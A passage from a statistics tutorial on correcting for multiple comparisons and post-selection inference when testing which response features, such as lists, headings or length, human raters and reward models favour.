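| Features found | | 10 uncorrected | 3 | 4 | 6 | 2 |

Benjamini–Yekutieli finds the fewest features, even though it limits the more lenient error rate, because its limits exceed Holm's only from the fifth rank onward. It therefore helps only when many features have small p-values. Any method that keeps the FWER below 5% also keeps the FDR below 5%, so Holm's four features are a valid FDR list under any pattern of overlap. The researcher has no reason to report only the two that Benjamini–Yekutieli finds.

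### What overlapping features do to each method

Headings, bold text and lists tend to appear in the same responses, so their win rates rise and fall together. This overlap affects the four methods differently. The table shows how many of the original 32 features pass in two cases. In the first, an extreme example of overlap, the researcher adds ten rewordings of "is longer" to the 32 features, and all ten have p-values below 0.00001. In the second, the ten added features have no effect, and none has a p-value below 0.05.

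| Method | Original pool | After adding ten versions of a strong feature | After adding ten features with no effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bonferroni | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Holm | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| Benjamini–Hochberg | 6 | 8 | 6 |
| Benjamini–Yekutieli | 2 | 4 | 2 |

Bonferroni's threshold becomes stricter with every feature the researcher adds. Holm's method removes the ten strong duplicates first and then treats the other 32 exactly as before, but duplicates that don't pass make it stricter. *Confidence limits, error bars and method comparison in molecular modeling. Part 2* illustrates the problem with two tests that are the same without the researcher knowing it. Including both adds no information but raises the number of tests, so the researcher may miss a real effect.

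Adding strong duplicates makes Benjamini–Hochberg more lenient, because each one raises the rank of every feature with a larger p-value. The features with p-values of 0.012 and 0.020 now pass, although their p-values haven't changed. The procedure still controls the FDR for the whole list, because the duplicates are real findings and lower the share of false ones. But a reader who ignores the ten versions of "is longer" and looks only at the new findings will see a higher share of false positives. The researcher should merge near-duplicates before testing, using only the responses and the features' wording to identify them.

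Overlap also makes false positives occur together, as in the earlier case of 200 worthless features that are really 20, each described in ten ways. Benjamini–Hochberg finds nothing in 95% of such searches, and in the other 5% it declares at least ten features significant, all of them false positives. The FDR is still exactly 5%. Kanduri, Mamica and colleagues (2025) warn biologists about this in *Beware of counter-intuitive levels of false discoveries in datasets with strong intra-correlations*. Bonferroni's method would produce a false positive in only 0.5% of such searches, a tenth of the intended 5%.

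The proof behind Benjamini–Hochberg covers independent features and certain kinds of positive dependence. It doesn't cover pairs such as "uses lists" and "writes in continuous prose", where having one feature makes the other less likely. In the worst case, the FDR for 32 features could reach 4.06 × 5%, or about 20%.

### Using the overlap: the permutation of the largest statistic

Westfall and Young (1993) developed a method that accounts for the actual overlap between features instead of guarding against the worst case. The researcher repeatedly scrambles the choices, recalculates the statistic for every feature each time, and records only the largest. These largest values show how strong the strongest feature looks when choices are unrelated to all of the features. Scrambling leaves the responses unchanged, so headings, bold text and lists still occur together. The cut-off for all the real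 results is the value that the largest statistic exceeds in only 5% of the scrambled datasets.

If the 32 features overlapped so much that they behaved like ten independent ones, the p-value cut-off would be about 0.005. Five features in the table would pass, compared with three under Bonferroni's method. Both cut-offs would limit the FWER to 5%. For the 200 features that are really 20, the cut-off would fall from a win rate of 54.1% to 53.4%.

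If every comparison came from a different person, the researcher could scramble the choices by swapping the winner and loser in each comparison with a probability of one half. If each rater judged many comparisons, separate swaps would remove the similarity between a rater's choices and make the cut-off too low, so the researcher should instead swap all of a rater's choices or none of them.

Let $t_{rj}$ be the number of times rater $r$ chose the response with feature $j$ minus the number of times they chose the one without it. The statistic for feature $j$ is

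$$T_j = \frac{\sum_r s_r\, t_{rj}}{\sqrt{\sum_r t_{rj}^2}}.$$

In the real data, every $s_r$ is +1. In each scrambled dataset, $s_r$ is +1 or −1 at random, with the same value for all of that rater's features. A rater who chose lists 30 times and rejected them ten times becomes one who did the reverse, but their strength of feeling about lists and its connection with their feelings about headings stay the same. With $B$ scrambled datasets, the corrected p-value for a feature is

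$$\frac{1 + \#\{b : \max_k |T_k^{(b)}| \ge |T_j|\}}{1 + B}.$$

Dividing by the square root in $T_j$ puts common and rare features on the same scale. With raw win rates, rare features would produce nearly all the largest values, and the resulting cut-off would be too high for common features.

*Permutation inference for the general linear model* (Winkler et al., 2014) describes this swapping of whole blocks and an alternative, shuffling observations only within each block. Here that means shuffling each rater's choices among their own comparisons, which preserves habits such as favouring the left-hand response but erases personal tastes. It therefore tests whether these raters' choices are connected with the features at all. Swapping whole raters tests whether people in general lean one way, and it assumes that, if people are indifferent on average, tastes for and against a feature are spread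 symmetrically. When the same prompts recur, the prompt can be the block instead. For a reward model, the researcher reverses the signs of all the score gaps for a prompt together.

Restricting the scrambling reduces power. *Multi-level block permutation* reports that the loss is unavoidable but should be small in large datasets. With very few blocks, no result can be significant at the 0.05 level. Five raters, for example, allow only 32 patterns of signs, so the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 2/32, or 0.0625. Controlling for length requires a further step, because scrambling the choices also breaks their connection with length. The usual solution is to predict the choices from length alone and then scramble the residuals.

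### A close relative applied to 5,420 concepts

*Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* applies a similar method to features from an SAE trained on outside text. One application reanalyses an experiment in which some participants read an explanation of inflation that blamed pent-up demand after the pandemic. The next day, participants explained inflation in their own words. The dataset has 758 responses and 5,420 concepts, and each test checks whether reading the explanation changed how often a concept appeared.

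The method multiplies each person's deviation from the average by a random number drawn from a normal distribution, instead of scrambling labels. Each person's number is the same for every concept, which preserves the correlations between concepts. Repeating this many times shows how large the largest statistic tends to be by chance.

106 concepts passed this cut-off, while 97 passed Bonferroni's. The gain is small because cut-offs rise slowly with the number of tests. Even if the overlap made 5,420 concepts equivalent to half as many, the cut-off would fall only from about 4.4 standard errors to 4.3. Modelling the overlap matters most when it is extreme, as with ten wordings of the same feature.

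Controlling a different error rate helped more. The method can limit the probability of five or more false positives to 5% by using the fifth-largest statistic instead of the largest. This version found 162 concepts, and one can be fairly confident that at least 158 are real. In a second experiment, where people read a news article about inflation, the number of concepts rose from three to 17. This is a useful compromise between the FWER and the FDR for someone who can tolerate a few errors but wants more assurance than a guarantee that holds only on average over many searches.

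The guarantee holds only in large samples and when the permitted number of errors is small. One of the paper's applications tests 5,435 concepts on just 138 texts. The paper therefore recommends a check in which the researcher randomly assigns people to fake treatment groups and counts the discoveries, all of which must be false. A preference researcher can run the same check by randomly shuffling the recorded choices.

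### Intervals for the features that passed

Ordinary 95% intervals miss the true value too often for features that passed a test, and Benjamini and Yekutieli (2005) proposed a simple adjustment. If the researcher selects $R$ of $m$ features, each selected feature gets an interval with a confidence level of

$$1 - \frac{R}{m} \times 0.05.$$

For the six of 32 features that passed the Benjamini–Hochberg test, the adjusted confidence level is 99.06%. These intervals extend 2.60 standard errors on either side of the estimate instead of 1.96, which makes them about a third wider than 95% intervals. The interval for the sixth feature, which has a win rate of 53.1%, runs from 50.2% to 56.0% instead of from 50.9% to 55.3%.

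The adjustment limits the false coverage rate, the expected share of reported intervals that miss the true value. Like the FDR, this rate is an average over the selected features, and the proof of the limit likewise covers independence and some kinds of positive dependence. If the researcher selects features by the Benjamini–Hochberg method, the adjusted intervals always exclude 50%, so they are consistent with the tests.

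The adjusted interval can be wide when few features pass. Suppose a feature with a true win rate of 52% is the only one of 200 to pass Bonferroni's cut-off. The adjusted interval contains the true win rate more than 99% of the time, compared with 18% for the ordinary one, but it extends 4.1 points in each direction. The adjustment also does not change the estimate, so a report would still give the win rate as about 54.5%, with an interval wide enough to include 52%.

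### Knockoffs

All the methods so far can find that headings, bold text and lists are each preferred, even if raters care only about lists. Knockoffs, which Barber and Candès introduced in 2015 and Candès and colleagues extended in 2018, instead test whether a feature helps to predict the choice when all the other features are known. They also limit the FDR across these tests.

The researcher first generates a fake copy of each feature without looking at the choices. Swapping any set of features with their copies must leave the statistical pattern of the whole table unchanged. For example, the copy of "uses headings" must be correlated with bold text and lists in the same way as the original. The copy can't influence raters, because it exists only in the researcher's table.

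Next, the researcher fits one regression to all the originals and copies together and compares the size of each original's coefficient with that of its copy:

$$W_j = |\hat\beta_j| - |\tilde\beta_j|.$$

If raters care about lists, the original should have the larger coefficient and $W_j$ should be well above zero. If headings add nothing once the regression includes lists, the original and its copy are interchangeable, and $W_j$ is as likely to be negative as positive. The number of strongly negative values therefore estimates how many strongly positive ones are false. To keep the FDR below $q$, the researcher selects every feature with $W_j \ge \tau$, where $\tau$ is the smallest value of $t$ that satisfies

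$$\frac{1 + \#\{j : W_j \le -t\}}{\#\{j : W_j \ge t\}} \le q.$$

The 1 in the numerator makes the method unsuitable for short lists. Even with no negative values beyond $-t$, the ratio can't fall to 5% unless at least 20 features pass. At $q$ = 0.1 the minimum is ten. A researcher with 32 candidates and six real effects would usually find nothing at the 5% level.

In *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, Enkhbayar (2025) applied knockoffs to a small language model, Pythia-70M. An SAE for one layer of the model had 32,768 features. Enkhbayar kept the 512 with the highest average activation and measured them on 4,096 sentences from film reviews labelled positive or negative. This filter didn't use the labels, so the correction only has to account for those 512. With $q$ = 0.1, the method selected 129 features. The rule implies that at most 11 features had equally strong negative values.

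Enkhbayar concludes that about a quarter of the features carry information about sentiment and the rest don't. The selected features support the first part of this claim, but the others may have failed selection because their effects were too small to detect or because they share information with other features. Enkhbayar also reports that $W$ was on average 5.4 times as large in the selected features as in the others, ignoring sign for the latter. This comparison is circular, because the method selected features for having a large $W$. Taking the top quarter of pure noise in the same way would give a ratio of about 2. Enkhbayar calls the five features with the most negative $W$ misleading, but under the method's assumptions, features that don't matter would produce such values.

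The FDR guarantee is also less certain here than the paper suggests. Enkhbayar generated the copies from a normal distribution with the same correlations as the real features. SAE features are zero on many inputs, and one of the top three was active on only 5% of the sentences. A normal distribution approximates such a feature poorly, so the original and its copy may not be interchangeable even if the feature doesn't matter. The experiment used a single random seed, and another set of copies could produce a different list. The reported classifier accuracy of 77.4% comes from the training data, so it doesn't help confirm the selection.

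A valid selection also doesn't show what changing a selected feature inside a model would do. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, selected SAE features with Benjamini–Hochberg tests and then switched them off one at a time. In one example, which they picked afterward for illustration, the model was completing a sentence about the language people speak in Turkey. Switching off the top-ranked of 39 features barely changed the probability of "Turkish", while switching off the 23rd raised it from 0.349 to 0.403. Across four models, the features' association with the output correctly predicted the direction of the change in only 17% to 35% of cases. Developers who remove length or hedging from a reward model therefore need to test the effect of the removal.

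### The case against correcting

Some researchers, such as the epidemiologist Kenneth Rothman in 1990, have argued that no adjustments are needed for multiple comparisons. According to *A comprehensive review of methodologies and application to use the real-world data*, Rothman objected to the assumption that chance explains every finding, because scientists presume that nature follows laws people can discover. He also pointed out that reducing false positives means missing more real associations.

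*Inconsistent multiple testing corrections* (2024) objects on different grounds, calling it a fallacy to judge an individual hypothesis by the error rate for a family of tests. If a researcher planned to test bullet points, the p-value of 0.007 means the same thing whether or not they also tested apologies. But this argument doesn't apply if they report bullet points because that feature had the strongest result. They would have reported apologies if apologies had the strongest result, so the error rate that matters is that of the whole search.

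Sjölander and Vansteelandt (2019), in *Frequentist versus Bayesian approaches to multiple testing*, call Rothman's position extreme, but they also advise against formal adjustment and would rely on informal judgement. Greenland and Hofman (2019), in *Multiple comparisons controversies are about context and costs, not frequentism versus Bayesianism*, reply that this advice may be defensible when an analysis addresses one focused question, but that the right approach depends on the context and on how harmful each kind of error is. Preference research supports their view. Someone checking whether a reward model favours dangerous medical advice may reasonably accept many false alarms to avoid missing a real problem, but someone about to retrain the model because of one feature should not.

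### Shrinking the estimates instead

Gelman, Hill and Yajima (2009), in *Why we (usually) don't have to worry about multiple comparisons*, agree that multiple comparisons cause problems but propose a hierarchical model instead of the usual corrections. They doubt that effects in social science are ever exactly zero, so they worry less about false positives than about estimates with the wrong sign or size. The usual corrections widen intervals but leave exaggerated estimates unchanged. A hierarchical model treats the true effects as draws from a common distribution, estimates the spread of that distribution, and pulls each estimate towards the centre.

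In the example with 200 features, suppose the measured win rates have a standard deviation of 1.5 points around 50%. Chance alone would produce 1.118 points. Variances add, so the true effects have a variance of about $1.5^2 - 1.118^2 = 1.0$. A feature's shrunken effect is then

$$\frac{\text{variance of true effects}}{\text{variance of true effects} + \text{standard error}^2} \times \text{measured effect} = \frac{1.0}{1.0 + 1.25} \times 4.5 = 2.0 \text{ points.}$$

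After correction, a measured win rate of 54.5% falls to 52.0%, with a 95% interval from 50.5% to 53.5%. If the true effects varied more, with a standard deviation of 2 points, the estimate would fall only to 53.4%.

The amount of evidence needed under the model also depends on how much the true effects vary. With a standard deviation of 1 point for the true effects, a measured win rate has to be 3.3 points from 50% before its shrunken interval excludes 50%, which is less than the 4.1 points required by the Bonferroni correction. If the standard deviation were half a point, the win rate would have to be 5.4 points from 50%.

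Gelman and colleagues tested the approach on simulations based on a study of exam coaching in eight schools. The true effects differed little between schools, and the measurements were noisy. Ordinary tests found at least one significant difference between schools in 47% of simulations, and only 63% of the significant differences had the right sign. The hierarchical model found at least one significant difference in 5% of simulations, and 89% had the right sign. Gelman and colleagues also compared average test scores across US states, where real differences are large, and the model supported more claims than an FDR correction did.

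These simulations drew the true effects from a normal distribution, matching the model's assumption, but real preference effects may not be normally distributed. Suppose one of the 200 features is a refusal with a true effect of 15 points. Including it raises the estimated variance of the true effects to about 2.1, and the model shrinks the 15 points to 9.4, five standard errors below the measurement. A distribution with heavier tails, which allows for a few very large effects, would mostly avoid this. The features must also be similar enough to share a distribution, and Gelman and colleagues acknowledge that this is harder to achieve when the effects measure unrelated things.

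They also accept that corrections can make sense where many effects are zero or very nearly zero, as in genetics. Their example is the survey of attractive parents and their daughters, for which they count 20 possible comparisons. Correcting for 20 comparisons lowers the Bonferroni threshold to 0.0025, so the survey's p-value of 0.015 isn't significant.

A preference researcher can combine the two approaches, using Holm's or Benjamini and Hochberg's method to decide which features to report as findings and a hierarchical model to estimate how large their effects are. If the report also gives the estimate and standard error for each of the 32 features, including the 22 with p-values above 0.05, readers who prefer another correction can apply it themselves.

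## Drawing valid conclusions from the same data that chose the features

An analyst may have already searched the only available set of comparisons for features. If the candidate pool is known and each feature had its own test, corrections such as Holm's can still identify which features have real effects. But they don't fix exaggerated estimates, and they don't cover a regression whose features were chosen using the same data. Post-selection inference is a group of methods for these two problems.

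### What a selected regression estimates

LMSYS's two coefficients for lists, with and without a control for length, are both correct, because the meaning of "the effect of lists" depends on which other features are in the regression.

Lee, Sun and colleagues (2016), in *Exact post-selection inference, with application to the lasso*, define the target separately for each set of features $M$. It is the list of coefficients that would predict the outcome best with unlimited data:

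$$\beta^M = \arg\min_b \; E\,\lVert y - X_M b \rVert^2,$$

where $y$ holds the outcomes and $X_M$ the values of the features in $M$. With three candidate features there are 12 such coefficients, because each feature can appear with neither, either or both of the others. With 32 candidates there are about 69 billion. All of them are fixed numbers, and the data only determine which ones the researcher estimates. If two researchers select different sets, they can report different effects for lists without contradicting each other.

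A 95% interval for a selected feature can have unconditional or conditional coverage. Unconditional coverage means that 95% of all studies produce an interval containing the true value, whichever feature each study selects. Conditional coverage means that this also holds among the studies that select one particular feature. Neufeld, Perry and Witten (2026), in *Inference conditional on selection*, show the difference with a simulation in which one candidate had a true effect of four standard errors and the others had none. They computed a Bonferroni-corrected 90% interval for the candidate that looked strongest in each dataset. This interval contained the true value in 98.3% of all datasets, including every dataset where the candidate with the real effect was selected. When a candidate with no effect was selected, the corrected interval contained the true value only 81% of the time, and the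 ordinary uncorrected interval never did.

Neufeld and colleagues prefer the conditional standard because, without it, a researcher who picks the wrong feature is also likely to misjudge that feature's effect. They accept that others may prefer the unconditional standard, since conditional coverage sometimes requires giving up nearly all statistical power. The conditional standard seems more relevant to a developer about to retrain a reward model because of one reported feature, since the developer will act on that feature alone.

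### Correcting an estimate for having passed a cut-off

Suppose the researcher with 200 features and 2,000 comparisons for each reports only those that pass Bonferroni's cut-off of 3.66 standard errors. One feature passes at 3.9 standard errors, a win rate of 54.4%. An ordinary analysis compares 3.9 with every value the estimate could have taken. Conditional inference compares it only with values that would have passed, because the researcher would not have reported the others. If the true effect is $\theta$ standard errors, the chance that a passing estimate is $z$ or higher is

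$$\Pr(Z \ge z \mid |Z| > c) = \frac{1 - \Phi(z - \theta)}{1 - \Phi(c - \theta) + \Phi(-c - \theta)},$$

where $c$ is 3.66 and $\Phi$ is again the area to the left under the standard normal curve. The denominator is the chance of passing in either direction.

The corrected estimate is the $\theta$ that makes this chance one half. Statisticians call it median-unbiased, because over many studies it is too high as often as it is too low. For $z$ = 3.9, the corrected estimate is about 1.2, where the numerator (0.0035) is half the denominator (0.0070). This lowers the estimated effect from 4.4 points to about 1.4. The values of $\theta$ that put the chance between 2.5% and 97.5% form a 95% interval.

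| Measured effect, in standard errors | Measured win rate | Corrected win rate | Ordinary 95% interval | Conditional 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.7 | 54.1% | 50.0% | 51.9% to 56.3% | 49.5% to 54.4% |
| 3.9 | 54.4% | 51.4% | 52.2% to 56.6% | 49.6% to 56.1% |
| 4.5 | 55.0% | 54.5% | 52.8% to 57.2% | 50.2% to 57.2% |
| 8.0 | 58.9% | 58.9% | 56.8% to 61.1% | 56.7% to 61.1% |

The correction hardly changes an estimate of eight standard errors, because a feature with an effect that large would almost always pass the cut-off. Near the cut-off, the correction is large and sensitive to small changes in the data. The first and third rows differ by only 18 votes out of 2,000, but their corrected win rates are 50.0% and 54.5%.

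The conditional p-value for the 54.4% win rate is 0.38, whereas the Bonferroni-corrected p-value is 0.02. The two are consistent because Bonferroni's method counts passing such a strict cut-off as evidence, while the conditional method assumes the feature passed and uses only how far the win rate exceeded the cut-off. A researcher can use Bonferroni's or Holm's method to decide whether raters care about the feature, and the conditional estimate to judge how much. The researcher's report should explain this, since readers who see a significant test beside an interval that includes 50% may suspect an error.

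This use of conditional inference doesn't depend on how the features overlap, because whether a feature passes a fixed cut-off depends only on its own win rate. Unlike shrinkage, it requires no assumption about how the 200 true effects are distributed. Lee and colleagues prove that intervals with conditional coverage also limit the false coverage rate.

### When the lasso chose the features

Many searches use the lasso, a regression with a penalty on large coefficients, to choose several features at once. It minimizes

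$$\tfrac12 \lVert y - X\beta \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_j |\beta_j|.$$

The penalty sets many coefficients to exactly zero, and the features with nonzero coefficients are the selected set. A larger $\lambda$ selects fewer features.

The central result of Lee and colleagues is an exact description of the datasets that lead to a given selection. Let $r$ be the part of the outcomes that the lasso's fit leaves unexplained, and let $s_j$ be +1 or −1 according to the sign of feature $j$'s coefficient. The lasso selects the set $M$ with those signs when

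$$x_j^\top r = \lambda s_j \ \text{ for } j \text{ in } M, \qquad |x_k^\top r| < \lambda \ \text{ for } k \text{ not in } M.$$

The product $x^\top r$ measures how strongly a feature is still associated with the unexplained part of the outcomes. The first condition determines the selected coefficients, whose signs must match $s$. Once the researcher fixes $M$ and $s$, both conditions become linear inequalities in the outcomes, $Ay \le b$.

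The researcher can now treat the coefficient for lists much like the win rate that had to pass 3.66 standard errors. They hold fixed the part of the data that is independent of this coefficient and imagine moving the coefficient up or down. All the inequalities hold between a lower limit $V^-$ and an upper limit $V^+$, and beyond those limits the lasso would have selected a different set or different signs. The estimate therefore follows a normal curve cut off at $V^-$ and $V^+$. If the true coefficient is $\mu$ and the standard error is $\tau$, the chance of an estimate of $x$ or lower is

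$$F_\mu(x) = \frac{\Phi\big(\tfrac{x-\mu}{\tau}\big) - \Phi\big(\tfrac{V^- - \mu}{\tau}\big)}{\Phi\big(\tfrac{V^+ - \mu}{\tau}\big) - \Phi\big(\tfrac{V^- - \mu}{\tau}\big)}.$$

The 95% interval contains every $\mu$ for which $F_\mu(x)$ lies between 0.025 and 0.975. *Post-Selection Inference for Sparse Estimation* (Suzuki, 2023) gives the matching p-value, which is twice the smaller of the two tail areas computed at $\mu = 0$.

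Fixing the signs makes the computation easy but can waste a lot of information. In the 54.4% example, fixing the direction as well as the fact that the feature passed would widen the interval from 49.6%–56.1% to about 37%–56%. The researcher can avoid this by combining the ranges for all possible signs, though ten selected features would require 1,024 ranges. *More powerful post-selection inference, with application to the Lasso* (2018) goes further by conditioning only on the lasso having selected the feature in question, which leaves the estimate a wider range of possible values.

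Lee and colleagues tried their method on a diabetes dataset, where the lasso selected four variables. For the strong effects, the conditional intervals were almost the same as ordinary ones. Splitting the data in half made intervals about 1.4 times as wide. One blood measurement was significant in the ordinary analysis but not after any valid correction.

The method assumes that outcomes are normally distributed with a known variance. If there are more rows than features, an estimate of the variance is usually good enough. Outcomes can be correlated, as one rater's choices may be, if the researcher can supply the correlations. Win-or-lose choices are not normally distributed, so logistic regression needs an approximation that is accurate for large samples. *Post-selection inference for L1-penalized likelihood models* (2016) extends the truncated-normal calculation to logistic regression,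 and *Post-selection Inference in Regression Models for Group Testing Data* (2025) also uses approximate conditional distributions for it.

The inequalities must also describe every step the researcher used to choose the features. If the researcher adjusted $\lambda$ until 20 features remained, or chose it by cross-validation on the same choices, the inequalities for one fixed $\lambda$ don't fully describe the selection. Other selection methods need their own inequalities. *Exact Post-Selection Inference for Sequential Regression Procedures* (2014) derives them for methods that build a regression step by step.

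### Allowing for every regression the analyst could have run

Berk and colleagues proposed a different solution in 2013 that works even if nobody recorded how the analyst chose the regression. It uses a number $K$ large enough that, with 95% probability, no estimated coefficient in any possible regression on the candidate features is more than $K$ standard errors from its target. An interval of $K$ standard errors on each side of the estimate is then valid for whichever coefficient the analyst reports.

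How much wider the intervals must be depends on how correlated the features are. If they are uncorrelated, a feature has the same coefficient in every regression, and $K$ for 200 features is about 3.66, as in Bonferroni's method. In general, $K$ for 200 features can't exceed 15.3, because no coefficient can be further off than the most misleading weighted combination of the features. With 32 features, $K$ lies between about 3.2 and 6.8. In the diabetes example, the intervals were 1.36 times as wide as ordinary ones.

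This method suits an analyst who tried various controls informally but always worked from the same 32 features. It doesn't account for features the analyst invented along the way. As with Bonferroni's intervals, the estimate at the center is still exaggerated, and coverage is only unconditional.

### Reporting only the winner

Researchers often report only the feature with the highest win rate. *Inference on Winners* (Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey, 2024) covers this case, applying it to a trial of several social programmes in which the best performer becomes policy. The winner had to beat the runner-up, so the runner-up's estimate replaces the fixed cut-off. If the estimates are independent, the winner's estimate follows a normal curve cut off below the runner-up's estimate.

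Suppose the winner again has a measured win rate of 54.4%. If the runner-up is at 53.2%, the median-unbiased estimate for the winner is 54.0%. If the runner-up is at 54.2%, the estimate falls to 46.7%, which would mean that raters dislike the winning feature. The calculation is correct in that, over many studies, such estimates are too high as often as they are too low. But 46.7% should not be reported as a finding about raters, because it mainly reflects that a near tie leaves almost no information about the winner's effect once the analysis conditions on the win.

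Andrews and colleagues therefore also offer a hybrid interval, which has unconditional coverage and can't extend beyond a wide simultaneous interval. If the researcher allots half a percentage point of the 5% error allowance to the simultaneous interval, the hybrid for 200 features reaches at most 4.2 standard errors, or 4.7 points, on either side of the estimate. Bonferroni's interval always reaches 4.1 points, so the hybrid reaches only 0.6 points further at worst, and it is shorter when the winner is well ahead.

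### Using only part of the information to choose

A search that uses all the data can leave little information for estimating the effect. When a feature with a true win rate of 52% passes the 3.66 cut-off, its estimate retains about 12% of the information it would have had without selection. Several methods limit how much of this information the search can use.

Data carving, from Fithian, Sun and Taylor, starts like a sample split. The researcher searches the first 1,000 comparisons for features but uses all 2,000 to estimate the effect, conditional on what the first 1,000 selected. Suppose a feature had to be two standard errors above 50% in the first half to be selected. If its true win rate is 55%, the first half keeps about 68% of its information about that rate after selection, so the final analysis has the equivalent of 1,680 comparisons, compared with 1,000 for a plain split. Neufeld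 and colleagues report that carving is always more powerful than splitting, but that software for it is not readily available. Carving also requires a written selection rule.

Data thinning makes two noisy copies of each result instead of dividing the rows. Let $Z$ be a feature's measured win rate and $W$ be random noise with mean zero and the same standard error, 1.118 points. The copies are

$$Z^{(1)} = Z + W, \qquad Z^{(2)} = Z - W.$$

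The first copy of each result adds noise $W$ to the measured win rate $Z$, and the second subtracts the same noise. If the measured win rate is 54.4% and the noise is +0.9 points, the first copy is 55.3% and the second is 53.5%. The covariance of the two copies is $\mathrm{Var}(Z) - \mathrm{Var}(W) = 0$, which makes them independent if the results are normally distributed. The analyst can therefore look through all 200 first copies in any way, even choosing features on a hunch, and then use an ordinary test on the second copies. If features overlap, the noise must have the same correlations as the measured win rates.

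Each copy has a standard error of 1.58 points, the same as using half the comparisons, so thinning has no advantage over splitting when the comparisons are independent and plentiful. It helps when the rows are hard to divide, for example because every rater shares prompts with others. The analyst has to see only the first copies before choosing the features and, as with a random split, can draw the noise only once.

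Thinning also requires a correct standard error. In the earlier example of 100 raters who each made 20 correlated choices, the true variance was 2.9 times what the usual formula gives. Noise based on that formula would leave the two copies with a correlation of 0.49, so much of the chance error in the first would carry over to the second. Neufeld and colleagues saw a milder version of this problem in gene data. They divided cells of a single type into two clusters and tested 1,000 genes for differences between the clusters. Thinned data still gave p-values that were somewhat too small, probably because the counts didn't follow the assumed distributions.

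Thinning can't divide a single win-or-lose choice into independent parts, but *Post-selection inference for penalized M-estimators via score thinning* (Perry, Panigrahi and Witten, 2026) gives a method for logistic regression that doesn't require this. The researcher first fits a regression on all the features to estimate the variance of each choice, which is 0.25 when both responses are equally likely to win. The researcher then makes two copies of the choices, adding normal noise with that variance to one and subtracting the same noise from the other. A win, coded as 1, might become 1.4 in the first copy and 0.6 in the second. A lasso logistic regression on the first copy selects features, and an ordinary logistic regression on the second estimates their effects. The individual entries in the two copies aren't independent, but in large samples the sums that determine the selection are nearly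 independent of those that determine the estimates.

Perry and colleagues simulated logistic data with 40 features, of which ten mattered. Ordinary confidence intervals from reused data contained the true values too rarely, and score thinning gave narrower intervals than splitting the data. They also ran a linear simulation with observations correlated within groups of ten, as when each rater judges ten pairs, and handled this by giving the added noise the same correlation. The theory assumes a fixed number of features and a growing sample, and it covers selection by penalized regression rather than by a person browsing. In practice, standard lasso software often rejects the outcomes that thinning produces, such as 1.4 or −0.2.

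In their real example, 152 Scottish pupils reported whether they smoked and who their friends were. An ordinary logistic regression estimated boys' odds of smoking at 0.30 times girls', with an interval from 0.11 to 0.81. After score thinning selected variables describing the friendship network, the estimated ratio was 0.43, with an interval from 0.06 to 3.1. The data couldn't be split because those variables depended on the whole network.

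Data fission doesn't require the two parts to be independent. For binary choices, the researcher can flip each label at random with a known probability, search for features using the altered labels, then analyse the true labels while accounting for the altered ones. The analysis is valid however the researcher searches. But Perry and colleagues point out that if the logistic model is wrong, fission usually estimates something other than the intended effect. They also point out that the researcher can't easily control how much information goes to the search and how much to the analysis.

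Randomized conditional inference adds noise only when selecting features and uses all the original data for the estimate. According to Neufeld and colleagues, a very small amount of noise can greatly shorten the confidence intervals. Each selection rule still needs its own derivation.

### Methods that use the stability of the choice

Correcting for all 200 features is more conservative than necessary if only one could plausibly have won. Locally simultaneous inference, from Zrnic and Fithian, corrects only for the plausible winners. A simple version uses half a percentage point of the allowed error rate to identify them. With 200 features, that means allowing each estimate to be up to 4.2 standard errors from its true value. The winner and a rival could each be off by that much both in this study and in a hypothetical repeat, so the researcher can leave a rival out of the correction only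 if it is at least about 17 standard errors behind.

With 2,000 comparisons per feature, 17 standard errors is 19 points, and the method will usually exclude nothing. With 100,000 comparisons it is 2.7 points, so a feature that wins 65% of the time, when no other exceeds 62%, gets almost the ordinary interval. Selection also does the least harm under these conditions, but the method proves that the harm is small for the dataset at hand.

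Zrnic and Jordan instead make the selection stable by adding noise, much as the reusable holdout does. Their definition of stability limits how much more likely any choice can be with the actual data than under a rule that never saw the data. If the limit is a factor of $e^\eta$, the researcher divides the allowed error rate by about the same factor. With $\eta$ = 1, a 95% interval extends about 2.4 standard errors on each side of the estimate instead of 1.96. However, the simplest stable way to pick a winner from 200 features with $\eta$ = 1 adds noise on a scale of about eight standard errors, which would make the choice among features with 2-point and 5-point effects close to random.

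### Two objections from theory

Leeb and Pötscher showed in a series of papers that no method can reliably estimate how a post-selection estimate would vary over repeated studies. That variation depends on how often the feature would pass selection, which depends on its true effect. A feature passes 69% of the time if its true effect is half a standard error above the cut-off and 31% of the time if it is half a standard error below, but the data can hardly distinguish these two cases. A larger sample shrinks the standard error but doesn't remove the problem, because some true effects will still be within half a standard error of the cut-off.

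This is a good reason not to estimate a standard error by resampling the data, rerunning the selection each time and measuring the spread of the results. It doesn't rule out conditional intervals, and according to Lee and colleagues, Leeb and Pötscher acknowledged this. To build a conditional interval, the researcher tries every possible effect in turn, calculates the exact distribution of estimates that pass selection for each, and keeps the effects that fit the observation, so there is no need to estimate the variation at the unknown true effect.

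Kivaranovic and Leeb raised a more practical objection in 2021. They proved that conditional intervals of the kind Lee and colleagues construct can have infinite expected length. In the cut-off example, if the analysis fixes the direction of the effect, an estimate that passes the cut-off by $\delta$ standard errors has a lower limit roughly $3.7/\delta$ standard errors below it. That is about 15 standard errors below for an estimate that passes by 0.24, and about 370 for one that passes by 0.01. Very close passes are rare, but they happen often enough to make the average length infinite. The intervals in the table of win rates avoid this problem because the feature could have passed in either direction.

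Most intervals can be short even when their average length is infinite. In a simulation with 200 observations, Neufeld and colleagues found that conditional intervals could be extremely long when effects were weak, but that when effects were strong, their median length was shorter than with splitting or thinning. Randomized selection avoided the very long intervals. The theorem is therefore a reason to avoid fully conditional intervals for a list of borderline features, but a much weaker reason to avoid them for features well past the cut-off.

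### When nobody can write down the selection rule

Full conditional inference, carving and randomized conditional inference all fail when a language model proposes features after reading the data. Suppose a model reads 500 pairs with the winners marked and proposes the feature "acknowledges the user's frustration". To use any of these methods, the researcher would need to know which other sets of winners would have led the model to the same proposal, and no list of inequalities describes those sets. The same problem arises when a person reads some winning responses and thinks of a feature.

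Simultaneous methods don't need the selection rule, but they do need a complete list of candidates. A person can pick freely from 200 features fixed in advance, but the methods fail if the person or the language model can add new ones. The locally simultaneous method still needs a way to work out which selections are plausible, and score thinning needs a penalized regression.

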